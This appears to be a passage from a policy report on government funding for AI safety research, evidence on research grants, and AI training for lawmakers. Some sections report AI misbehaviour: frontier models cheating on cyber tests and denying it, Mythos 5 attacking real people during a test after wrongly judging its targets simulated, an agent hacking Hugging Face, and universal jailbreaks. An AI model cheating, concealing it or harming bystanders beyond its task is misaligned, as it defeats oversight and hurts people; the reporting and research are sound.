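The American testing centre, CAISI, is an in-house institute like AISI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. For fiscal 2026 Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. Because the $10 million is a maximum, this wording doesn't guarantee CAISI any money.

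The president's budget for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). (The $11 million is slightly more than the $10 million appropriated.) The stated purpose is to speed up innovation, spread American AI around the world and secure America's dominance over foreign competitors. The centre's five areas of work, which NIST (2026) listed in March, include secure deployment, but also promoting the adoption of AI and tracking competition with China. Some of the increase would therefore pay for things other than safety research.

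Supporters in the U.S. House made a similar case in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), asking for full funding of NIST's work on AI testing, security and interpretability to maintain "the United States' edge" in the technology. This argument probably wins some votes that an appeal to catastrophic risk would not, but it also gives NIST a reason to favour research that helps American companies sell their products.

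The same budget request that could benefit CAISI would cut the laboratory programmes of its parent institution, NIST, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, would fall from $8.75 billion to about $4 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. But Congress rejected a very similar request the year before, when the president asked for $3.9 billion for the NSF. The fiscal 2027 science spending bill was still a committee draft in the Senate on November 12.

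The NSF awards grants after panels of scientists assess the proposals and NSF staff decide which to fund. In 2023 it started a programme on safe machine learning with Open Philanthropy, the donor now called Coefficient Giving. The first 11 projects received $10.9 million in total, about 0.12% of the NSF's current annual budget. The agency also supports safety research through broader programmes, such as its university AI institutes, so its total funding for safety research is higher.

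DARPA spends more than $4 billion a year on research of all kinds. From 2019, its GARD programme developed defences against inputs designed to deceive AI systems, such as a sticker that makes a camera misread a road sign. A newer programme, SABER, tests whether enemies could disrupt AI systems on the battlefield. Civilian developers can use some of this robustness and security research. But DARPA's managers choose projects for their military value, and it is hard to say how much of the agency's budget counts as safety research.

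Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, American universities usually keep the rights to inventions they make with federal grants, and the government gets a licence to use them. As in Britain, the government has to add further conditions to a grant if it wants everyone to benefit.

The Genesis Mission is a much larger programme that will use AI, government data and the Energy Department's supercomputers to speed up scientific discovery. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Even spread over ten years, that would be 50 times CAISI's appropriation. The same day, the president's senior science adviser told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The mission may produce useful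 tools for safety researchers, but its purpose is to advance science, so counting it as safety funding would be a mistake.

A discussion draft of a bipartisan House framework would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal 2027 to 2029, five times the annual sum in the House science committee's bill, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, so the article's term "funded mandate" is too strong.

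### Canada, the European Union and Asia

Canada opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million (about US$7 million) a year. Two organisations run its research. CIFAR, a non-profit research organisation, funds academics who propose their own topics, and the government's National Research Council works on questions that officials want answered. Letting academics propose topics protects some long-term research from changes in what officials want, although the annual budget is small for two organisations to share.

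The European Commission buys some of its research under contract. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of work to help its AI Office assess dangers from general-purpose models, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The office specifies what it wants and normally owns the result. Contracts suit a regulator that needs a particular test, such as one for loss of control, which common public benchmarks didn't cover in 2025, but they're a poor way to find ideas the office hasn't thought of. The EU also supports academic work on safe and secure AI through Horizon Europe, its main research programme, where recipients own their results.

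Singapore put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 and made the centre its AI safety institute in 2024. Because the funding predates the centre's safety role, it also covers work on privacy and other technologies for trustworthy data sharing. An institute at a university can recruit academics and publish research more easily than one inside a ministry, but it may have less influence over policy.

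In March 2024 India approved about 104 billion rupees over five years for its IndiaAI Mission. It allotted 204.6 million rupees, roughly $2.5 million, to "safe and trusted AI". That is 0.2% of the total, compared with 44% for computing power. The government has used the money for university projects on subjects such as reducing bias and making models forget particular data. In January 2025 India announced a safety institute, which relies on a network of existing universities and research bodies instead of a large central staff.

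### Designs that governments have not adopted

In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation, published a plan for a National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security. The center would build on CAISI, adding staff and secure facilities for testing the most capable models. The plan keeps the advantages of an in-house institute and is meant to fix the American version's main weakness, its small size. As with other in-house institutes, a new administration could still change the center's priorities.

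Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, suggested prizes for AI safety research when he testified to Congress in 2023. Prizes appeal to legislators because the government pays only if somebody succeeds. They would work best for problems with a clear test of success, such as building a tool that detects a hidden flaw the organisers have planted in a model. They would do little for basic research, where nobody yet knows which results to reward.

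The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, has proposed a non-profit that would use AI to rewrite old open-source software in programming languages that rule out many common security flaws. It would be a "focused research organisation", which hires a full-time team for a few years to do one large task and then closes. This model suits work that is too large for a university group and too unprofitable for a company. The project would improve safety by making software harder to attack, whichever AI model the attacker used.

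The most expensive idea is an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a blueprint for a European version that would cost tens of billions of euros. Member countries would pay jointly, which could make each less likely to leave the work to others. The laboratory would build its own frontier models, so scientists could study them without a company's permission. But it would then be developing powerful AI as well as making it safe, so people who think frontier models are advancing too fast might prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

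### The main sums

The amounts below overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. For example, the Alignment Project's funding includes contributions from AISI and ARIA, and CAISI's appropriation is part of NIST's.

| Programme | Sum | Years | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI, planned budget | £66m, then £60m a year | 2025/26, then to 2029/30 | Testing, research and advice to government |
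| UK: AISI, extra money | £120m | Announced October 2026 | Testing, research and technical standards |
| UK: Alignment Project | Over £27m | First round, 2025–26 | Grants to 60 projects; includes company and philanthropic money |
| UK: Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59m | Whole programme | Tools for proving that software and other systems are safe |
| UK: Scaling Trust (ARIA) | £49.8m | Whole programme, calls from 2026 | Secure dealings between AI agents; initial prize pool of £8m |
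| UK: AI Biosecurity Lab, public cash | £100m | Announced October 2026 | Using AI to detect and respond to biological threats |
| UK: AI Biosecurity Lab, company support | Up to £200m | Announced October 2026 | Credits, computing and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| UK: Nvidia pledge | $250m | Five years | Company-supplied computing capacity for university researchers |
| US: NIST's AI research | At least $55m | Fiscal 2026 | AI research and measurement, including CAISI |
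| US: CAISI | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 | Testing and standards, and promoting American AI |
| US: CAISI, president's request | $28m | Fiscal 2027 | The same; Congress has not appropriated it |
| US: NSF safe machine learning | $10.9m | 2023 awards | 11 university projects; includes philanthropic money |
| US: Genesis Mission | $5bn | Pledged July 2026 | AI for scientific discovery, not safety |
| Canada: AI safety institute | C$50m | Five years from 2024 | Academic grants and government research |
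| EU: AI Office contracts | About €9m | Tender in 2025 | Help with assessing risks from general-purpose models |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | S$50m | From 2022 | Trust technologies, including AI safety |
| India: safe and trusted AI | 204.6m rupees | Five years from 2024 | University projects and tools for responsible AI |

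## Does public money make AI safer?

Nobody has measured whether public spending on safety research reduces harm from AI. But economists have studied what research grants achieve in medicine and energy, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been testing frontier models since 2023. There is fairly encouraging evidence that public money leads to extra research, but weaker evidence that this research makes anyone safer.

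### Do grants add research or replace it?

A grant achieves nothing if it pays for work that a company or donor would have funded anyway. Comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones can't show whether grants made a difference, because funders pick promising fields, which might have done well regardless. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using the funding rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research. Panels of scientists score the applications, and each institute funds them in order of score until its money runs out. Applications just above the cut-off are about as good as those just below it, so luck largely decides which ones succeed. If ten applications from one research area fall near the cut-off, about five should get money. If seven do, the area has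 received two more grants than expected, for reasons unrelated to how promising it was.

An extra $10 million from these windfalls for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, or about one for every two or three grants. Azoulay and colleagues counted all company patents in related areas, including those that didn't build on NIH-funded work, so the total would not have risen if the grants had only replaced companies' own research. Half of the patents that resulted from the funding were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address.

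Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, made a similar comparison among small firms that applied for research grants from the US Department of Energy. An early-stage grant, usually about $150,000, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19% according to an earlier draft (Howell 2014, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*). The effect was stronger for firms short of cash. Santoleri et al. found that grants to small firms had large effects across many regions and industries. These effects came from the money, not the prestige of winning, since firms that received only a "quality stamp" without any money did no better.

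The larger second-stage grants of $1 million had no measurable effect except a small increase in patents, according to *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's NBER summary of this research. This may have had more to do with who applied than with the size of the grant. Almost 40% of first-stage winners didn't apply for the second stage. A disproportionate share of them had attracted venture capital, and they apparently didn't apply because the rules excluded firms that had changed strategy or were mostly owned by investors. Grants also seem to have displaced private investment in larger firms that won many of them. For AI safety, these results favour modest grants to new groups over large ones to established companies. AISI's grants of £50,000 to £200,000 are close in size to the energy grants that worked.

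Howell and three colleagues also compared two kinds of competition run by the US Air Force. In conventional competitions, firms had to solve a narrowly specified problem, such as replacing silver paint on aircraft. In open ones, they could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt the firm's technology, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect. This is a reason to let safety researchers propose their own topics, although a regulator that needs a particular test still has to ask for it.

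These findings apply only partly to AI safety. Drug companies look for publicly funded discoveries because they can sell the resulting drugs, but companies would have less reason to use a finding about a rare catastrophe. Patents also measure invention, and many never improve anyone's health. The studies looked at whether grants displaced private investment, but in AI safety, public grants may displace philanthropy, which now spends more than $1 billion a year on the field. If a government funds a project that a donor was about to fund, the donor can support something else, and the real gain from the grant is that other project.

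Howell and others studied declines in federal research funding by linking grant records from 22 American universities to patents, publications and tax data. When funding fell, researchers published less, especially basic and highly cited work, but were twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent. This was partly because companies replaced some of the federal money and kept more of the results for themselves. Industry funding for safety research might therefore keep researchers employed but make their findings harder for rival developers to use.

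### Higher salaries or more researchers?

Even a grant that doesn't displace other funding may do little if there are too few people to hire. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each cost $200,000 a year, and a government adds $40 million a year. At current salaries, this would pay for 200 more researchers. If nobody else can do the work, employers will bid against each other until pay rises by 20%, and no extra research will happen. If the number of researchers rises by 1% for every 1% rise in pay, the money will add about 95 people, and the rest will go to higher salaries.

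The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that American research spending had a serious problem: much of it raised researchers' pay instead of buying more research. He estimated that ignoring this made the spending look 30–50% more effective than it was. Howell and Brown found in *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?* that small firms that won energy grants and similar awards raised pay for existing employees, especially the longest-serving, but also hired more people.

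Safety research probably has a worse shortage of researchers than most fields, because AI companies compete for the same people and can pay far more than a university. That is a reason to increase spending gradually and to fund doctoral students and scientists from other fields, who add to the supply. The Alignment Project's invitation to cognitive scientists makes sense for this reason. Money for computing power is also less likely to end up in salaries.

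### Safety research that makes AI more capable

AI safety research can also make AI systems more capable, as learning from human feedback did, and a more capable model can do more damage if its safeguards fail. So it might be a problem when a company turns publicly funded safety research into a product, whereas the NIH can call it a success when a company does the same with medical research.

*Safetywashing* (2024) examined whether the field could distinguish progress in safety from progress in capabilities. The researchers gave each of many models a capabilities score based on tests of general ability, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) followed that score. If models rank in almost the same order on a truthfulness benchmark as on the capabilities score, a funder can learn little from a better truthfulness result except that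 the model is more capable.

Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. Results on alignment, truthfulness, scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check) and resistance to a fixed set of hostile inputs were highly correlated with general ability. The correlation was fairly low for bias, resistance to attackers who adapt their methods, and whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It was negative for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the risk of helping someone make weapons, so more capable models tended to do worse on these.

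The correlations show that a government could fund work on truthfulness, watch the scores rise and credit its grants with an improvement that would have come from bigger models anyway. They don't show that the work itself makes models more capable. The paper also calls alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. That is a much stronger claim than the correlations support, because a theory can be right even if the tests people have based on it are poor.

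The study is now old, and more recent results suggest that better models aren't automatically safer in the most important ways. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening.

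Public money is better spent on problems like these than on ones that larger models will solve anyway. A funder could ask applicants to show how much their method improves a safety result compared with how much it improves general ability. Some safety research will inevitably improve both, but this is probably tolerable in a small public programme. Companies already spend billions of dollars on making models more capable, so a few accidental contributions would add little to that work, while the same research could noticeably advance the much smaller field of safety.

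### Can outsiders study the models that matter?

Universities usually can't examine leading commercial models. AISI can test them before release, but only because developers voluntarily give it access, and events in autumn 2026 showed how easily it could lose that access.

In early September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan,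 2026).

The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for the change. He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). More money for AISI would not have solved this problem. A law could force companies to give access, as the EU's does, but a British law might be hard to enforce against an American company if the White House objected.

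Researchers can study open-weight models without a developer's permission, because anyone can download and examine them. In tests of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A university group can therefore study the internals of a model that is only slightly behind the best, at least in hacking ability. But its findings may not apply to a closed model with different training and safeguards, and it can't find the flaws in a product it isn't allowed to examine.

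Good access is also of limited use without enough computing power. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, because a model may succeed at hacking only when testers let it work for longer. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute as writing that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An underfunded tester could therefore do harm by making people think a model is safer than it is.

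### How long results take

Azoulay and colleagues point out that public research takes a long and unpredictable time to affect industry. This is a bigger problem in AI than in medicine. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, said that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moves compared with governments.

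The Alignment Project made its first awards in February 2026, seven months after its launch. A three-year project that began then would end in early 2029, when the models it first studied would be long out of date. Most of the 60 grants are too recent to judge.

Government testers can work much faster. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and AISI and the American testing centre, CAISI, assessed the model's hacking abilities that month. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026).

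But a quick test of one model loses most of its value when a better model replaces it, while a new way to detect deception could take three years to develop and still be useful for years afterwards. The delay is therefore a good reason to have both an institute and a grant programme, but a weaker reason not to fund long projects, unless the most dangerous period arrives before they finish.

### New names and new priorities

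A long project also has to survive changes of government. In 2025, Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes and gave them new priorities, with rather different results.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle kept loss of control in the institute's remit, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

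Some experts objected. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle insisted the work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, said its focus had always been on security, according to Fortune (2025).

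Kyle and Hogarth seem to have been largely right about research on catastrophic risks. Within a month, AISI published its approach to preventing misuse and loss of control, and it has since started the Alignment Project. Research on bias lost the support of a well-funded institute, although Kyle's department said other programmes would cover it. Whether this made public research better or worse depends on which harms people care about most. It does show that a minister can remove a subject from an institute's work with a single announcement.

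The American change had a more political purpose. Lutnick complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The renamed centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American AI with foreign AI and resist other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The statement did not mention loss of control, which was still largely hypothetical.

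Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the centre kept evaluating models, although people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. According to NIST, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's web page under its latest name, also features research on how AI agents cheat in tests. This research is closer to alignment work than one would expect from the centre's official mandate.

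In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Curi reported. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The same month, an executive order directed other agencies, including the National Security Agency, to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities.

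The ban on publishing was apparently incomplete, because the centre has since released at least two assessments, of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Both are Chinese models, so the public learns nothing new about American ones from these assessments. Classified research can help a government protect itself, but universities can't use it to improve their tests, and rival developers can't use it to fix the same flaw in their own models. Secrecy therefore removes much of the benefit to others that justified public funding.

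Politicians from both parties have objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish its research where possible, arguing that open findings help American companies and researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna asked the Commerce Department to explain the changes in leadership and restrictions on publishing. The centre therefore has some political protection, although both men emphasised competition with China. A law giving it a permanent role would make it harder to abolish, but wouldn't necessarily stop an administration from changing its leaders or keeping its findings secret.

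### What publicly funded research has produced

The best evidence that public money can make AI safer is the flaws AISI has found in companies' products. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the institute discovered. These companies have their own testers and strong reasons to find such flaws, so AISI probably caught some that privately funded testing had missed. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan says the aim is to find and fix vulnerabilities before many people use a system.

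Neither American report lists a flaw that CAISI found. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British institute is more effective, and AISI does have several times the money and staff. However, companies may not be free to publish what CAISI tells them, so the comparison is only suggestive. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.)

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of its tests. AISI's researchers tried to find universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase, according to the technology news site DIGIT. They still got round the safeguards of every system they tested. Companies strengthened these safeguards themselves, partly in response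 to AISI's work, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to public money.

Some of the institute's research concerns questions that companies might prefer not to investigate. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, AISI and academic researchers had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company selling a persuasive chatbot would have little reason to fund this research, but the finding is useful to people who run elections or write rules for political advertising.

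AISI's most revealing work in 2026 began with its own mistake. In July it gave AI agents internet access during a hacking test so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a few runs, agents acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

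AISI's researchers then recreated the test in a simulation to find out why. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often decided its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that developers treat misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation isn't real, since a model can give the same reason when the victims are real.

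The incident also shows that publicly funded safety research can itself be dangerous. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests while it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and redesigned them. It resumed most of its work by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A private laboratory might have learned the same lessons, but AISI published the failure and the changes so that other testers could avoid the same failure.

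Other organisations also use the institute's tools. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, runs tests with Inspect, AISI's free testing software. In June 2026 AISI released more of the code behind its evaluations. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said in April that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work after it tested an earlier version of Mythos, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

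Binding rules that use the results are harder to find. Transformer credits AISI with "feeding into regulatory regimes" but doesn't name a rule that relies on its findings. The EU's AI Act may offer the most direct route, because it requires developers of the riskiest models to use state-of-the-art tests, and anyone can use AISI's published tests.

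## What training do lawmakers and officials get?

Lawmakers and officials can already take many AI courses, but few cover the dangers that prompted the proposal. A course may teach people to use AI tools, explain how AI works, or describe the severe harm it might do. Total attendance is a poor measure of how many people understand the risks, because it includes both civil servants who learn to summarise letters with a chatbot and senators who spend an hour hearing about loss of control.

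Severe risks here are large-scale misuse, such as a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, and loss of control over an AI system. Most courses also cover bias, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. These problems are already common, and a lawmaker may reasonably care about them more. But knowing about biased hiring software doesn't help much with a bill on testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, so counting lessons on bias as teaching about severe risk would be misleading.

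The biggest programmes teach people to use AI tools. In June 2025 the British government promised practical AI training to every civil servant in England and Wales, more than 400,000 people, mainly to save them time. The following month it announced that Google Cloud would help to train up to 100,000 civil servants in digital and AI skills by 2030. Such training may improve policy somewhat, since officials who have seen a chatbot invent a reference will probably be more sceptical of the next one. But it won't teach them how to question a company whose AI agent has escaped from a test environment.

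### Stanford's courses

The best-known course for congressional staff is probably the one that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has run since 2022. HAI's booklet for the August 2026 course, *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists 24 participants and 15 numbered sessions over three days, plus three evening events and visits to a robotics centre and a national physics laboratory. Eleven of the participants worked for Democrats, ten for Republicans and three for committees.

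That is one aide for every 22 members of Congress, and attendance isn't growing. According to LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers*, 24 people attended in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 26 in 2024, split almost evenly between the parties each year. Stanford appears to pay for the trip, since a 2024 travel form filed with the U.S. House names the university as sponsor.

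The participants are few but well placed. In 2026 they included aides to Ted Lieu, who wants a kill switch in AI systems, to Jay Obernolte, who wrote the bill on the federal testing centre, and to Josh Hawley, who wants a federal programme to assess AI. They also included the chief clerk of the Senate Appropriations Committee, which helps decide whether to fund the testing centre.

Four of the 15 sessions explain the technology, covering data, chips, robots and agents. Another four are about what people can do with AI in health care, schools, government and science. Six deal with wider policy, including energy, business, national security and how to update old laws. That leaves one session on safety, which takes up one hour of fifteen and a half. (The Tuesday dinner discussion on American-led innovation, with the head of the chipmaker Nvidia among the speakers, lasts longer.)

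Even the safety session has little to do with severe risk. Its description uses driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft as its main examples, and mentions biased inputs, changing conditions and systems whose decisions are hard to explain. These are mostly problems of accidents and robustness. The governance session covers institutes that evaluate AI, and the agents session raises "delegation of control", but neither description mentions biological weapons or AI systems that escape from their developers. The national security session is largely about espionage, even though OpenAI's agent had hacked Hugging Face a month before.

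The course was not planned around AI safety, but the subject may well have come up in discussions that the course description doesn't cover. One speaker on governance, the political theorist Rob Reich, had advised the US AI Safety Institute in 2024–25, and Hawley's aide came with a stated interest in alignment and control.

Stanford has also taught far more people in the executive branch, though less intensively. Stanford HAI's *Empowering Policymakers* (2025) describes an online series for government employees that HAI runs with the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing and office space. The series covers technical foundations, uses of AI in the public sector and ways to reduce risk. In 2024 it grew from six sessions to eight, and enrollment reached a record of more than 3,500 people.

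The federal government has more than two million civilian employees, so even if all 3,500 enrollees had worked for it, the course would have reached about one in 600. Some enrollees were state and local staff, because GSA opened the 2024 series to them, and some may not have finished the course.

Three smaller Stanford programmes follow much the same pattern. A one-day camp in December 2024 brought 35 Californian policymakers to the campus to discuss the governance of large models, AI in schools and AI in government. Stanford and the learning platform Apolitical offer a self-paced online course for public servants, which had enrolled more than 1,700 people by January 2025. Stanford HAI's *Policymaker Education* also lists a leadership programme that combines online study with a workshop and aims to prepare participants to introduce AI in their agencies and train colleagues. Google's charitable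 arm, Google.org, supports the leadership programme with a gift.

Other universities have held shorter events. In July 2024, experts from Johns Hopkins met with about 50 congressional staffers in Washington to discuss AI in government, national security and ethics, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024). Princeton had run similar sessions for Congress and federal agencies that May and June.

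### Courses for members of parliament

American courses mostly teach staff, but South Africa has trained many of its lawmakers. Stellenbosch University announced in June 2026 that it had recently taught more than 200 members of parliament, over 40% of the 490 members of the two houses (*SU Policy Innovation Lab helps equip Parliament for AI*, 2026). Probably few voluntary courses anywhere have reached so large a share of a national legislature.

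The sessions covered data, algorithms and digital infrastructure, then transparency, bias and accountability. Members compared how other countries govern AI and worked through cases where oversight had mattered. They also discussed how Parliament could use AI, for instance to translate proceedings or analyse bills.

The lab's researchers wanted members to be able to question the government about its own AI systems. A member might ask whether a department collected its data lawfully, whether a citizen can challenge an automated decision, or whether a contract will leave the state dependent on one supplier. These are good questions for a country that buys most of its AI from abroad, but they would be less useful to a legislature deciding what a frontier developer must do before releasing a model. The university's announcement omits how long the training lasted and who paid for it, so the training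 is hard to compare with Stanford's, which lasted three days.

Parliaments that want to design their own course can follow an outline from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a worldwide organisation of national parliaments. *Training for data literacy and AI literacy* recommends different training for members, senior managers and technical staff. Members would learn the basics of AI, its uses in legislative work, its risks and ethical implications, how their own parliament governs it, and principles such as transparency and human autonomy. The IPU doesn't specify how long members' training should last, because their schedules vary so much.

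The risks the outline lists for members are privacy, bias and "societal impacts". A teacher could cover loss of control under "societal impacts", but nothing in the outline suggests it. Most of the outline is about parliaments' own use of AI. Technical staff get more on security, including how to guard against prompts that trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) offers ministries and parliamentarians a course with a similar balance, *AI for Government*. UNDP runs it for groups of 15 to 40, online or in person, in English, French or Spanish. The course treats governments as regulators of AI, users of it and promoters of a local AI industry. The part on regulation covers ethics, bias, transparency and accountability, while the other two parts are about how to benefit more from AI.

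### Laws that require training

The main American law is U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), known as the AI Training Act. It required the director of the Office of Management and Budget to provide an AI training programme within a year and at least annually after that. The programme covers executive-branch employees who manage programmes, buy goods and services, handle logistics, estimate costs, or develop and test systems. Agency heads can add other staff. The Act excludes the Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and it doesn't apply to Congress.

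The training must cover:

- the science behind AI and how AI systems work
- ways AI can benefit the federal government
- the risks of AI, "including discrimination and risks to privacy"
- ways to reduce those risks, including work on reliable, safe and trustworthy AI
- future trends, including those that affect national security

OMB must update the material at least every two years, measure participation and consider participants' comments, but it doesn't have to test whether they learned anything. The Act requires OMB to provide the training but doesn't require eligible employees to take it. The section expires in October 2032.

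The Stanford series seems to be the main programme that meets these requirements. It has the required sponsors and covers most of the required topics. But Stanford's partnership with OMB and GSA began around 2022, while Congress was still passing the Act, so the government might have offered much the same course anyway. Stanford HAI's current list of courses still links to the 2024 edition, so it is unclear how much teaching has taken place since.

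Congress has tried to extend the Act without success. Senators Gary Peters and Mike Braun introduced a bill in 2023 to train federal managers, but it never became law. In June 2025 Representative Nancy Mace introduced a bill that would put GSA in charge, cover more employees and let agencies include AI in their other training, according to congress.wiki's *AI Training Extension Act of 2025* (2025). It doesn't seem to have advanced since. Separately, the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to add the security problems of AI to its yearly cybersecurity training.

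Texas has gone further in one respect, by making training compulsory for the people who need it. Since September 2025, many state and local employees who use a computer for at least a quarter of their work have had to complete approved AI training every year, and so have some elected officials. The course has to explain how AI might be used in their jobs and teach good practice, so it is clearly training in how to use AI tools.

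Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply in February 2025. It required organisations that supply or use AI systems, including public authorities, to make sure that the staff who work with those systems know enough about AI. The knowledge required depends on the person's job and the people the system affects. A benefits office would have to teach its caseworkers about the software that flags suspicious claims, but not about weapons or loss of control. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a weaker duty on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy.

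None of these laws requires members of a national legislature to learn about AI. A legislature would have to impose that requirement on itself, which is conceivable. In 2017 the US House voted to make all its members take training on workplace rights and harassment. But that vote followed a wave of scandals, and compulsory training is easier to justify when it covers members' own conduct than when it covers one area of policy.

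### Briefings

Several recent briefings focus mainly on severe risk. Senator Bernie Sanders scheduled a private one-hour session for his colleagues on September 16, 2026. According to Curi, the planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

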